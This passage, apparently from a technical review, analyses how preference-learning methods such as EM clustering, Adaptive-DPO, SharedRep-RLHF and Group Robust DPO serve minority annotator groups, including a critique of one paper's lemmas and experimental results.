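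### Why a small group needs more

If 50 of 1,000 annotators belong to a minority and the sorting misplaces 5 per cent of each group, the cluster that the developer takes for the minority will miss two or three minority members and include about 48 of the 950 majority annotators. About half of that cluster then belongs to the majority. With two groups of equal size, the same error rate would leave each cluster 95 per cent pure.

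A minority cluster that is 90 per cent pure needs a lower error rate the smaller the minority is. The bound above turns that rate into a number of disputed pairs per person:

| Minority's share of annotators | Misplacement allowed | Disputed pairs each, $p=0.7$ | Disputed pairs each, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 27 | 5 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 42 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.58% | 60 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 78 | 14 |

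The number of comparisons needed from each annotator rises with the logarithm of the group's rarity, so it only triples when the group shrinks from half the annotators to one in a hundred. But every annotator has to provide that many, including those in the majority, because majority annotators with too few comparisons can be sorted into the minority group by mistake. The developer could instead ask only suspected minority members for more comparisons, provided it then sorts them again.

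A cluster that mixes minority and majority annotators is easy to mistake for a pure one. The majority members were sorted into it because their recorded choices happened to favour the minority's answers at least half the time, so on those choices the cluster's members seem to agree fairly well. If the same people made new comparisons, the two groups' preferences would cancel out in an evenly mixed cluster. A developer should therefore test a cluster's reward model on comparisons that weren't used to sort the annotators.

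The soft version of EM keeps the minority cluster purer but misses more of the minority's members. Because $\eta_k$ enters the formula, a person starts with odds of 19 to 1 against belonging to a 5 per cent group. Suppose everyone judges 13 disputed pairs and $p=0.7$. Assignment by best fit alone misplaces about 6 per cent of each group, and only 44 per cent of the people in the minority cluster belong to the minority. When the starting odds are included, a person must side with the minority on at least nine of the 13 pairs to be judged more likely a member than not. About 90 per cent of the people who reach that threshold are members, but a third of the minority fall short, and most of their weight goes to the majority's model.

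EM may also find a different division, because it searches for the split that makes the recorded choices most probable overall, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose a 5 per cent minority opposes everyone else about length, with $p=0.9$ on both sides. Giving the minority a separate reward improves the average log-likelihood on length comparisons by 0.080. Suppose annotators also divide evenly over bullet points, with $p$ only 0.7. Splitting them along that line improves the average log-likelihood on bullet-point comparisons by 0.082. If the dataset has equally many comparisons of each kind and the developer allows only two groups, the highest-likelihood solution splits annotators over bullet points and does not separate the minority. The obvious remedy is to allow more groups than one expects to find, but each group then has less data.

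Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, drawing each user's answers to 32 survey questions from the real distribution of answers in that user's country. The British users, 15 per cent of the total, were the smallest group in the experiments and supplied about 7,200 comparisons. Accuracy on British choices was 68.1 per cent with one model for everybody and 71.0 per cent with EM, slightly above the 70.3 per cent from models trained with the true country labels. For Indonesia and Mexico, EM did slightly worse than the single model. These figures slightly overstate EM's accuracy, because the researchers scored each country with whichever tuned model suited it best, whether or not EM had assigned that country's users to that model.

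They then combined the models by minimising the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far a model's reward for a group falls short of what the group's own model achieves. Under ordinary DPO, Mexico, with 30 per cent of the users, had the largest regret, 3.18, while Britain's was 0.78. The combined model cut Mexico's regret to 1.73 and Britain's to zero. A group's size was evidently not the only thing that determined how badly ordinary DPO served it.

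### What unlinked comparisons cannot reveal

All of this needs annotator IDs. Without them, the developer has only the fraction of choices that went each way on each pair. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what that fraction cannot determine. It describes a pair of answers by three quantities. The aggregate direction $\mu$ is the average choice when one answer counts as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, across people, of each person's own average choice. The third quantity, $\alpha$, is the fraction of responses that would have been a tie or a refusal if the form had allowed one.

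Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fit the same data, however large the dataset. If choices split evenly, everybody may be undecided from one moment to the next, or two camps may be firmly opposed, or nobody may have a preference at all.

Suppose 95 per cent of choices favour a warm answer over a short one. Then $\mu$ has magnitude 0.9, and $\tau$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.19. If $\tau$ is 0.19, 5 per cent of people always want the short answer. If $\tau$ is 0, everyone prefers the warm answer but picks the short one 5 per cent of the time. The first case calls for a separate reward and the second calls for no action, but a developer cannot distinguish them with any test on the anonymous data.

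Asking the same people the same question twice distinguishes a real minority from inconsistency that everyone shares. Saravanan and colleagues show that $\tau$ equals the covariance between a person's two answers. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves by exactly $\tau/2$. In the example, two different people disagree 9.5 per cent of the time under either explanation. Someone who answers twice never switches if the minority is real and consistent, but switches 9.5 per cent of the time if everyone is equally inconsistent. In that second case, there is only a 5 per cent chance that none of 30 people would switch.

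The paper's own guarantee requires far more. With the cut-off halfway between the two explanations and 95 per cent confidence, this one question needs about 17,000 repeated pairs of answers and 68,000 single comparisons. The numbers are this high because the guarantee has to cover every possible set of preferences, including ones much harder to tell apart than these two. Using repeats also relies on the second answer being a fresh judgement. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make a careless choice look like a firm one.

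An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$, which repeats cannot reveal. In the paper's simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to ignore disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. Adding either repeats or abstentions solved part of the problem, and adding both solved all of it. The simulations used data generated from the constructions in the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how human annotators behave.

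### Three answers instead of two

Chidambaram and colleagues reach a related result for whole reward functions. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary from person to person, and ask whether the distribution of weights can be recovered when every person makes one comparison and the number of people is unlimited. It can't. If half the people have weights $w$ and the other half $-w$, then on a pair where the first half's reward gap is $t$, the fraction choosing the first answer is

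$$\tfrac12\sigma(t)+\tfrac12\sigma(-t)=\tfrac12.$$

This holds for every pair, so two opposed camps look exactly like a population without preferences.

Unequal camps do leave a trace in the data. With 5 per cent of people at $-w$ and 95 per cent at $w$, the fraction is $0.95\,\sigma(t)+0.05\,\sigma(-t)$, which simplifies to $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(t)$. Even where the gap is enormous, one choice in twenty still goes the other way, whereas a single Bradley-Terry reward would predict almost none. But if there is no minority and everybody clicks at random on 10 per cent of the comparisons, the fraction is $0.9\,\sigma(t)+0.1\times\tfrac12$, which is the same expression. A developer who has only anonymous comparisons therefore cannot tell a 5 per cent minority with exactly opposite preferences from a 10 per cent rate of careless clicking.

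Asking people to choose among three answers distinguishes a minority with its own preferences from careless people. Suppose the majority ranks a long answer first, a medium one second and a short one last, and the minority ranks them in reverse. People in the minority will nearly always pick the short answer and almost never the medium one, while careless people will pick those two equally often. The same method distinguishes two equal camps, whose members mostly pick the long or the short answer, from a population without preferences, whose members pick all three equally often.

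The general theorem comes from econometrics. Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, for models of consumer choice, that one choice per person from three or more options determines the whole distribution of weights. People don't have to rank the other options. The theorem requires that the options vary enough along every feature, that extreme weights are sufficiently rare, and that what a person sees doesn't depend on what they prefer. The last condition fails if, for example, people choose their own prompts and those prompts reflect their tastes. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the work of Chidambaram and colleagues as a reason to collect richer feedback than binary labels.

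The theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't give the number of comparisons needed, but the accompanying experiment suggests that it is large. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each made one choice, picking the phrase that best described their personality. Two exactly opposite personality types each made up 30 per cent of the users, and a third type made up the other 40 per cent. With two phrases, EM reached accuracies of 51.5 and 55.0 per cent on the opposite types, hardly better than guessing. With three phrases, it reached 58.4 per cent on both. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0 and 77.3 per cent, so the third phrase closed only a modest part of the gap.

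Collecting several ordinary comparisons from each person also avoids the problem. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that one person's weights can be worked out from binary choices if the pairs vary enough and there are at least as many pairs as features. With 768 features, each person must make at least 768 comparisons, and more in practice, because a single choice gives only weak evidence of the underlying probability. Placing someone in one of two known groups is far easier, so 9 or 53 disputed pairs can be enough.

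### What a little information about annotators buys

Even two comparisons per person carry information that anonymous data lack. Shirali and colleagues, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this information to correct DPO. They aim to estimate the average reward across user types, which nobody can learn from anonymous comparisons. They prove that the usual estimation methods can't even recover how much the reward gap between two responses varies across user types.

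A dataset in which each comparison comes with another one by the same person is enough to estimate this variation. The researchers train a model to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices. They then ask it for the probability $J$ that one person would choose $y_2$ over $y_1$ twice. If $P$ is the overall fraction choosing $y_2$, then $J-P^2$ is the variance of the choice probability across people. Up to a factor of four, this is the persistent disagreement $\tau$ from above, but nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the model generalises from people's answers to different questions. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into a variance $V$ of reward gaps, and the corrected method replaces DPO's predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ by

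$$\sigma(\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average reward gap.

In a small simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's preferred answer, although the other two types' preferred answers had a higher average reward. The corrected version moved towards those two answers. The correction is approximate and does not identify or count the groups. A few people with strong opposing preferences can produce the same variance as many people with mild ones.

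Shirali and colleagues then ask what the best possible data would allow. Suppose one representative of every type judges every pair. On pairs where all of them happen to agree, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }y_2)}{P(\text{all choose }y_1)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap. The exponent is the average gap times the number of types. A version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs, with a suitable rescaling, therefore converges on the policy that is best for the average reward.

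This method has to discard every pair on which the annotator types disagree, which wastes more data where groups differ. If two of four types favour each side of a question, and each type chooses its own side 90 per cent of the time, all four agree in only 1.6 per cent of cases. If all four prefer the same answer, they agree in 66 per cent. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and converges on the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The proof assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the tuned and original models give them.

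Their test with Llama-3-8B doesn't show this drawback because they simulated the annotators and redrew the three choices on each pair until all three agreed, which is impossible with real people. They simulated three types of annotator, who wanted long, short and medium-length texts. The model tuned this way ranked 71.7 per cent of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels.

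Shirali and colleagues recommend giving up direct training. A developer can instead fit a reward model to each type, average the rewards, relabel all the pairs with the average and run DPO on the result. This uses every comparison, but the developer needs to know who belongs to which type, so the problem of sorting remains. The average also weights people equally, so a 5 per cent minority counts for 5 per cent of it. If everyone cares equally strongly, the average still favours the majority's answer on every disputed pair, even when the developer has learned the minority's reward perfectly.

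### When the minority counts as noise

Much work on preference data instead tries to remove the influence of unusual labels. *When Preferences Diverge* is unusually explicit about what this means for minorities. It proposes Adaptive-DPO, a method for image generators that reduces the influence of "minority samples", a term that covers both mistakes by careless or confused annotators and valid but niche tastes.

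The method compares the model's current predictions with those of averaged earlier versions of itself. A label gets a high score $u$ if these versions tend to predict the opposite choice and their predictions vary a lot. The label's weight in training is $1/(1+k u)$. For the older of the two image models, $k=10$, so a score of 0.1 halves the label's weight. The paper calls the two parts of the score "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both are calculated from the model's predictions, without any information about annotators.

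The score is based on the idea that a model learns the common pattern first, so labels that it keeps getting wrong are probably errors. But a model trained on pooled data also keeps getting a consistent minority's choices wrong, so those choices would look like errors too. If the score halved the weight of every comparison from a group with a 5 per cent share, the group's effective share would fall to 2.6 per cent.

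One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. The researchers asked 25 people which of two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat was better, and 18 chose the one on the left. The dataset labels the one on the right as better. Seven of the 25 agreed, so the label hardly looks like a mistake, but the method is designed to suppress labels like it.

Suppression works by the paper's measures. On a real dataset of 959,000 image comparisons, it raised the older model's automatic image-quality score from 0.16 to 0.43. But as in the paper's label-reversal test, the scoring was automatic and reflects general taste, so it favours a method that discards uncommon taste.

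*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts for disagreement without making this assumption. It fits a scale to preference gaps but does not interpret that scale as a measure of annotation noise, since people may disagree because a task was vague or because they want different things.

A developer who has annotator IDs can tell a minority member from a careless person who clicks at random, because the minority member's choices on some pairs help to predict their choices on others. This takes more data than telling a minority member from a majority member, because random clicking lies halfway between the two groups. By the same kind of bound as before, a 1 per cent error takes about 42 disputed pairs per person instead of 9 at $p=0.9$, and about 216 instead of 53 at $p=0.7$.

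Finding out whether a group exists requires fewer comparisons from each person, because the evidence adds up across people. The developer can fit a reward model to half of the suspected group's comparisons and test it on the other half. If the members were clicking at random, the model's accuracy would be close to 50 per cent.

Consistency doesn't prove that a choice expresses a preference, though. Someone who always picks the answer on the left is consistent, and showing the same pair in the opposite order will expose the habit. Someone who has misread the instructions and marks the worse answer every time is harder to catch, because their choices look just like those of a person with opposite tastes. The developer then has to ask annotators why they chose as they did. So Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement should be preserved.

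## Separate rewards for a known minority of 1 to 20 per cent: SharedRep-RLHF

A developer who knows each annotator's group, perhaps because annotators reported it when they signed up, can skip the sorting and fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. But the minority's reward model is then trained on few comparisons, and the developer still has to tune one language model for everybody. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues worked on both problems and tested minorities that supplied 1 to 20 per cent of the comparisons.

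### The max-min objective at work

The max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues looks for the language model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\hat r_u(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\},$$

where $\hat r_u$ is the reward model fitted to group $u$. Training repeats three steps. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts. Each group's reward model scores those answers, and the group with the lowest average counts as the worst off. A reinforcement learning update then moves the model towards answers that this group's reward model scores highly. Once that group's average has risen far enough, another group becomes the lowest and the updates switch to it. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which one is lowest.

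The formula does not include a group's share of the data. Suppose the short-answer people and the warm-answer people each have a reward of 1 for the answer they like and 0 for the other, and ignore the KL penalty. If the model gives the short answer with probability $q$, the first group's average reward is $q$ and the second's is $1-q$. Maximising the lower average gives $q=\tfrac12$, so a 5 per cent minority gets its preferred answer half the time.

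This only works if the reward models are accurate. Suppose the minority's model, trained on too few comparisons, scores the short answer 0.3 and the warm one 0.5. Both reward models now score the warm answer higher, so training drives $q$ to zero and the minority gets none of the short answers it wants.

An error in the overall level of the scores does as much harm. If the minority's model scores the short answer 2 and the warm one 1, the ranking and the gap between them are correct. But the minority's average score, $1+q$, is never below the majority's, $1-q$, so the majority always counts as worse off and $q$ goes to zero again. If the minority's scores are too low instead, training serves only the minority.

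Comparisons can't correct an error of this kind, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes no predicted choice. In the conference version, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that restricting rewards to weighted sums of known features makes groups comparable. That is true only if the features can't produce such a constant. A feature that records the prompt's topic, for instance, cancels out when an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, but it still adds to both scores.

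### What a small count does to a group's reward

For one group with $N_u$ comparisons and $d$ features, the bound of Zhu and colleagues is, in full,

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u^\star\|_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_u$ and $\theta_u^\star$ are the estimated and true feature weights, $B$ limits their size, and $\gamma$ gets smaller as the largest possible score grows. The norm on the left measures the error in predicted score gaps over the group's own pairs, plus a small contribution, set by $\lambda$, from whatever those pairs don't cover.

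With $\lambda=1/N_u$, the whole right-hand side shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. In a dataset of fixed size, cutting a group's share from 20 to 1 per cent therefore makes the bound $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times wider. Cutting the share from 20 to 5 per cent doubles the bound.

The bound is weakest in directions where the group's comparisons carry no information. With 768 features, 250 comparisons can determine the weights in at most 250 independent directions. In the other 518 or more, any weights fit the data equally well, and the error the bound allows doesn't shrink as $N_u$ grows.

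### Features learned from everyone

Mukherjee and colleagues start from the observation that groups usually agree about a good deal. They assume that all the groups' weights come from one shared matrix,

$$\theta_u = \mathbf{B}\,w_u,$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ has $d$ rows and $K$ columns. Each column is a trait, such as a liking for brevity, and $w_u$ holds the group's mixing weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Training fits $\mathbf{B}$ to everybody's comparisons and each $w_u$ to those of its own group. In the reward model, this amounts to one extra linear layer that all groups share, followed by one output per group.

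Sharing traits greatly reduces the number of weights to fit when there are many more groups than traits. Fitting 20 groups separately, with 768 features each, takes 15,360 weights. With three shared traits, the matrix has 2,304 entries and each group needs only three mixing weights. If the developer already knew the traits exactly, only three weights would have to be fitted for each group instead of 768, and by the formula above the group would need about 130 times fewer comparisons for the same guarantee at 95 per cent confidence.

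A minority with unusual tastes gains less. Because each group's reward is an average of the columns, columns that all favour warmth can't combine to produce a dislike of it. At least one column has to represent that dislike, and the model can learn it only from the minority's comparisons.

Moreover, the restriction has no effect when $K$ is at least the number of groups. With two groups, for example, any weight vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can be two of the columns of $\mathbf{B}$, with each group putting a weight of 1 on its own column and 0 on the rest. The rewards that best fit the comparisons are then the same as two separate models would find. All the experiments in the paper use two groups, with $K=2$ or $K=16$ for the main results, so the advantage they show must come from something other than a smaller set of possible rewards.

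### A guarantee for a group with no comparisons

The paper's central lemma nevertheless promises an improvement in every case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it states, every group $u$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{B}}\hat w_u-\mathbf{B}^\star w_u^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The count under the square root is now $N$, the size of the whole dataset, and the norm covers pairs from all annotators. If this were right, a group with 1 per cent of the comparisons would have as good a guarantee as the majority, and collecting more data from the majority would improve the minority's reward without limit.

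The lemma is false as stated. It sets no minimum for $N_u$, so it should also hold for a group that supplied no comparisons, and it implies that the error shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. But without comparisons from that group, $w_u$ doesn't appear in the training loss, so every choice of it fits the data equally well. If one column favours warm answers and the other short ones, the absent group might want either, and no amount of data from other people can show which.

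The mistake is that the proof treats every group as having the same error in its weights. Let $\Delta_u$ be the error in group $u$'s weights and $x_i$ the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$. The proof derives a sum over all comparisons in which each $x_i$ is multiplied by the error of the group that made that comparison, then takes a single $\Delta_u$ outside the sum. This step is valid with one group, and the lemma then reduces to the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

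If one keeps the groups' errors apart and treats the weights of all $U$ groups as one long list of $Ud$ unknowns, the same argument gives, leaving out the $\lambda$ terms,

$$\sum_u \frac{N_u}{N}\,\|\Delta_u\|^2_{\Sigma_u}\;\le\;C^2\,\frac{Ud+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}.$$

So the average of the squared errors shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But a group with a 1 per cent share has a weight of 0.01 in that average, so its squared error can be 100 times the limit on the right. To get a limit for one group, we divide by $N_u/N$, and the result depends on $N_u$ again instead of $N$.

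According to a second theorem, a policy based on shared features beats one based on a separate reward by at least $\rho_{\min}\xi_u$, minus a term for estimation error. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, and $\xi_u$ is a reward gap that every permitted reward must have on at least one prompt. One permitted reward scores every answer zero, so $\xi_u$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no advantage.

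Sharing features may still be a good idea. A correct bound would probably combine an error in the traits, which shrinks with data from all annotators, and an error in the group's mixing weights, which shrinks only with data from that group. Theory about individual annotators likewise sets a minimum number of comparisons per person.

### The cost of identifying the worst-off group

The paper's sample-complexity theorem gives a number of comparisons sufficient to bring the tuned model within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable max-min value. This number is the larger of two quantities. The first is the usual requirement for RLHF with a single reward, which is proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ and to a factor for how well the data cover the answers that the best model would give. The second comes from the max-min objective and is enough comparisons for training to identify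 the worst-off group correctly.

This extra term depends on how clearly one group is the worst off. The ideal model for each group alone is $\nu_u(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$, and its entropy measures how widely it spreads its answers. According to a lemma in the paper, the worst-off group has the highest entropy. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap in entropy between that group and the nearest other, the extra term grows roughly as $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, so a gap half as wide requires at least 16 times the data.

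The resulting number is too large for any developer to use. If the gap is a tenth of the largest possible entropy and answers are long, the part of the formula containing the gap is about 66 million, and several other factors multiply it. The theorem also gives only the total number of comparisons, not how many have to come from the minority, because it relies on the faulty lemma.

The entropy lemma also has a problem. If one group scores two answers $-1$ and $-3$ and another scores both 0, the first group is worse off whichever answer the model gives, but the second has the higher entropy because it is indifferent. The proof drops a normalising term that depends on the level of each group's rewards, and comparisons don't determine that level.

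The idea behind the theorem is still reasonable. When two groups are almost equally badly off, it takes more data to tell which is worse off, but a mistake also matters less.

### Film reviews

The experiments don't depend on these proofs. Mukherjee and colleagues compared MaxMin, which fits a separate reward for each group, with SharedRep, which adds the shared layer. Both then tune the language model with the max-min objective. A third model, trained with the same objective on the true rewards, shows what is possible without estimation error.

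In the first test, a small GPT-2 model continues film reviews from the IMDb collection, given their opening words. The majority's score depends only on brevity, while the minority's true score is 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. A formula replaces human annotators: it computes each group's score for both texts and always picks the higher one. The win rate is the fraction of prompts on which the tuned model's text gets a higher minority score than the ideal model's text.

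| Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, MaxMin | Minority win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.38% | 25.26% |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.21% | 26.01% |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.31% | 31.80% |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 23.97% | 31.49% |

The ideal model's minority score is 0.808. SharedRep scores higher than MaxMin at every minority share, and its score with a 1 per cent minority is higher than MaxMin's with a 20 per cent minority. Its lead in win rate varies more and is only 0.8 points when the share is 5 per cent.

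MaxMin's shortfall from the ideal grows by a factor of 1.6, from 0.135 at a minority share of 20 per cent to 0.218 at 1 per cent. The bound on the reward grows by a factor of 4.5 over the same range. The two are consistent because the bound is a worst case and applies to the reward's weights rather than the finished text, but a developer who used it to predict the shortfall here would have overestimated the growth.

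Under MaxMin, the majority scores lower than the minority at every minority share. With a 1 per cent minority, the majority reaches only 0.445 against an ideal of 0.848. It supplied 99 per cent of the data, so a lack of majority comparisons can't be the reason. A badly estimated minority reward could explain the result. If the minority's estimated scores are too low, it keeps counting as the worst-off group, and training neglects the majority. Under SharedRep, the majority scores between 0.670 and 0.767.

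### Arithmetic problems

In the second test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solves problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions. The two groups have less in common than in the first test. Both give correctness a weight of 20 per cent, but the majority gives the other 80 per cent to brevity and the minority gives it to a Socratic style of guiding questions.

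| Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, MaxMin | Minority win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.92% | 29.72% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.93% | 25.32% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.43% | 28.90% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.52% | 24.92% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.65% | 22.76% |

The ideal value here is 0.415. On both measures, SharedRep does better than MaxMin at minority shares of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and worse at 15 and 20 per cent. The gain of "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in win rate at a 5 per cent share, where MaxMin's win rate dropped sharply.

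At that share, the majority scored 0.687 under MaxMin, its highest score under that method. One would expect this if the minority's estimated reward was in the wrong direction or too high, because training would then serve only the majority.

SharedRep's minority score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplies more comparisons, which no theory of estimation error predicts, and MaxMin does worse at 5 per cent than at 1. These results make it doubtful that the table shows a trade-off in which shared features help a group with little data and hold back a group with more. The published margins of error, at most 0.004 in this table, look too small to include differences between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues say that MaxMin's lead at the two largest shares comes at the majority's expense. That fits the 20 per cent case, but at 15 per cent the majority also scored slightly higher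 under MaxMin, 0.538 against 0.530.

### Why sharing might help two groups

If the best-fitting rewards are the same with and without the shared layer, SharedRep's advantage probably comes from how training arrives at them. On film reviews, the reward models trained for five passes over the data in batches of 512. Suppose the dataset had 25,000 comparisons and MaxMin trained the minority's output only on the minority's comparisons. A 1 per cent minority would then fill less than one batch, so its output would receive five updates, one per pass. SharedRep's shared layer would receive about 245, because the majority's comparisons train it too. The minority's reward would start from features that already captured brevity, which both groups like.

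The effect of $K$ also suggests that training stopped short of the best fit. In principle, any $K$ of 2 or more allows the same rewards for two groups, so changing it within that range should not change the best fit. But when Mukherjee and colleagues varied $K$ on film reviews, $K=32$ gave the largest gain in the minority's score, whether the minority was 1 or 20 per cent. They used $K=2$ because it balanced the two groups better.

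A developer could check this with little compute by training MaxMin's minority reward until its accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving. If SharedRep's lead disappeared, the minority reward would have lacked training steps rather than data. Some of the lead might remain, because with 250 comparisons and 768 features many different sets of weights fit equally well, and starting from the majority's features could favour better ones.

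### When the majority is the worst off

A smaller test uses conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, generates the answers, and two existing reward models stand in for the annotators. The majority gives harmlessness a weight of 70 per cent and helpfulness 30 per cent, while the minority gives weight only to helpfulness. The majority has the lower scores in this test, so the max-min objective should favour it.

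With a 1 per cent minority, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, against an ideal of 0.032, but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This is worse than MaxMin's result by the max-min standard, which is based only on the lowest score. With a 10 per cent minority, the majority scored −0.221 under MaxMin and −0.244 under SharedRep. The two methods' win rates were close, at 33 and 34 per cent for the 1 per cent minority and 30 and 32 per cent for the 10 per cent minority.

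### Does a minority need a 20 per cent share?

Mukherjee and colleagues write that MaxMin needs a minority share of about 20 per cent before the minority reaches "some form of parity" with the majority. The claim comes from a plot of another film-review experiment, which repeats the set-up of Chakraborty and colleagues. In this experiment, the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones, so the groups differ from those in the film-review table above.

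The threshold doesn't carry over to the other experiments. In the table's version of the film-review task, the minority already scores higher than the majority at a share of 1 per cent. On arithmetic it is still far behind at 20 per cent, scoring 0.296 against the majority's 0.522. Equal scores are also a doubtful goal, because sentiment and length are different scales and the two groups' ideal scores differ. Each group's distance from its own ideal score is more informative. By that measure, MaxMin's minority in the film-review table hasn't caught up at 20 per cent, the largest share tested.

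A required share is also the wrong kind of quantity for a reward fitted to one group alone, where the count determines the error. To convert the shares into counts one needs the size of the datasets, and the paper states it only for the conversations, which number 10,000. For film reviews, it follows the prompt recipe from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. HackerNoon's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, a reprint of that paper's appendix, describes 25,000 review openings with six comparisons for each. Mukherjee and colleagues describe pairs of answers without mentioning six per prompt, so the total may be 25,000 or 150,000. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. Assuming one comparison for each, the minorities' counts would be roughly these:

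| Minority share | Film reviews, one comparison per opening | Film reviews, six per opening | Arithmetic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 1,500 | 75 | 100 |
| 5% | 1,250 | 7,500 | 375 | not tested |
| 10% | 2,500 | 15,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 15% | not in the table | not in the table | 1,125 | not tested |
| 20% | 5,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | not tested |

The 20 per cent claim then refers to 5,000 comparisons, or perhaps 30,000. That number would apply only to these simulated groups and to reward models built on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Human annotators sometimes choose against their own scores, which the simulated ones never do, so a human group would probably need more comparisons. A stronger reward model starts with better features and might need fewer.

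Because the datasets have a fixed size, these experiments can't show whether the minority's share matters in addition to its count. A further experiment could keep the minority at 5,000 comparisons while increasing the majority from 20,000 to 495,000, which would reduce the minority's share from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If only the count matters, the minority's score under MaxMin should hardly change.

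## Weighting a small group up or sampling more of it: Group Robust Preference Optimization

A developer who has only 50 comparisons from a minority can give each of them more weight in training or collect more. Weighting requires no new data and changes what a pooled reward learns, but unlike new comparisons, it adds no information about the minority.

### Training for the group with the highest loss

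Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built the weighting into DPO. Their method adds the annotator's group to the prompt, for instance as a line of text, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently. It then minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\pi\max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)=\min_\pi\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

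where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds group $g$'s comparisons and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The paper shortens the method's name to GRPO, which also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The name GR-DPO, which the paper uses for the DPO version, avoids the confusion.

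Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, its share of the data, and draw one of its comparisons. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Move the model's parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta_\theta\,\alpha_g (N/N_g)\,\nabla_\theta \ell$.

The constants $\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. With 50 minority comparisons in 1,000, about one step in 20 uses a minority comparison, and the factor $N/N_g$ makes each of those steps 20 times as large.

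Because the prompt names the group, a model flexible enough to treat the two versions of a prompt as unrelated could minimise each group's loss separately, and any positive weights would lead to the same result. Ramesh and colleagues prove a similar result, that the policy that is best for each group's own reward also solves the worst-group problem. In practice, the groups share the model's parameters and a limited number of training steps, so the weights affect which group's errors training corrects first.

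### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, bounded and limited in how fast it changes, which holds if the developer trains only the model's last layer. After $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most

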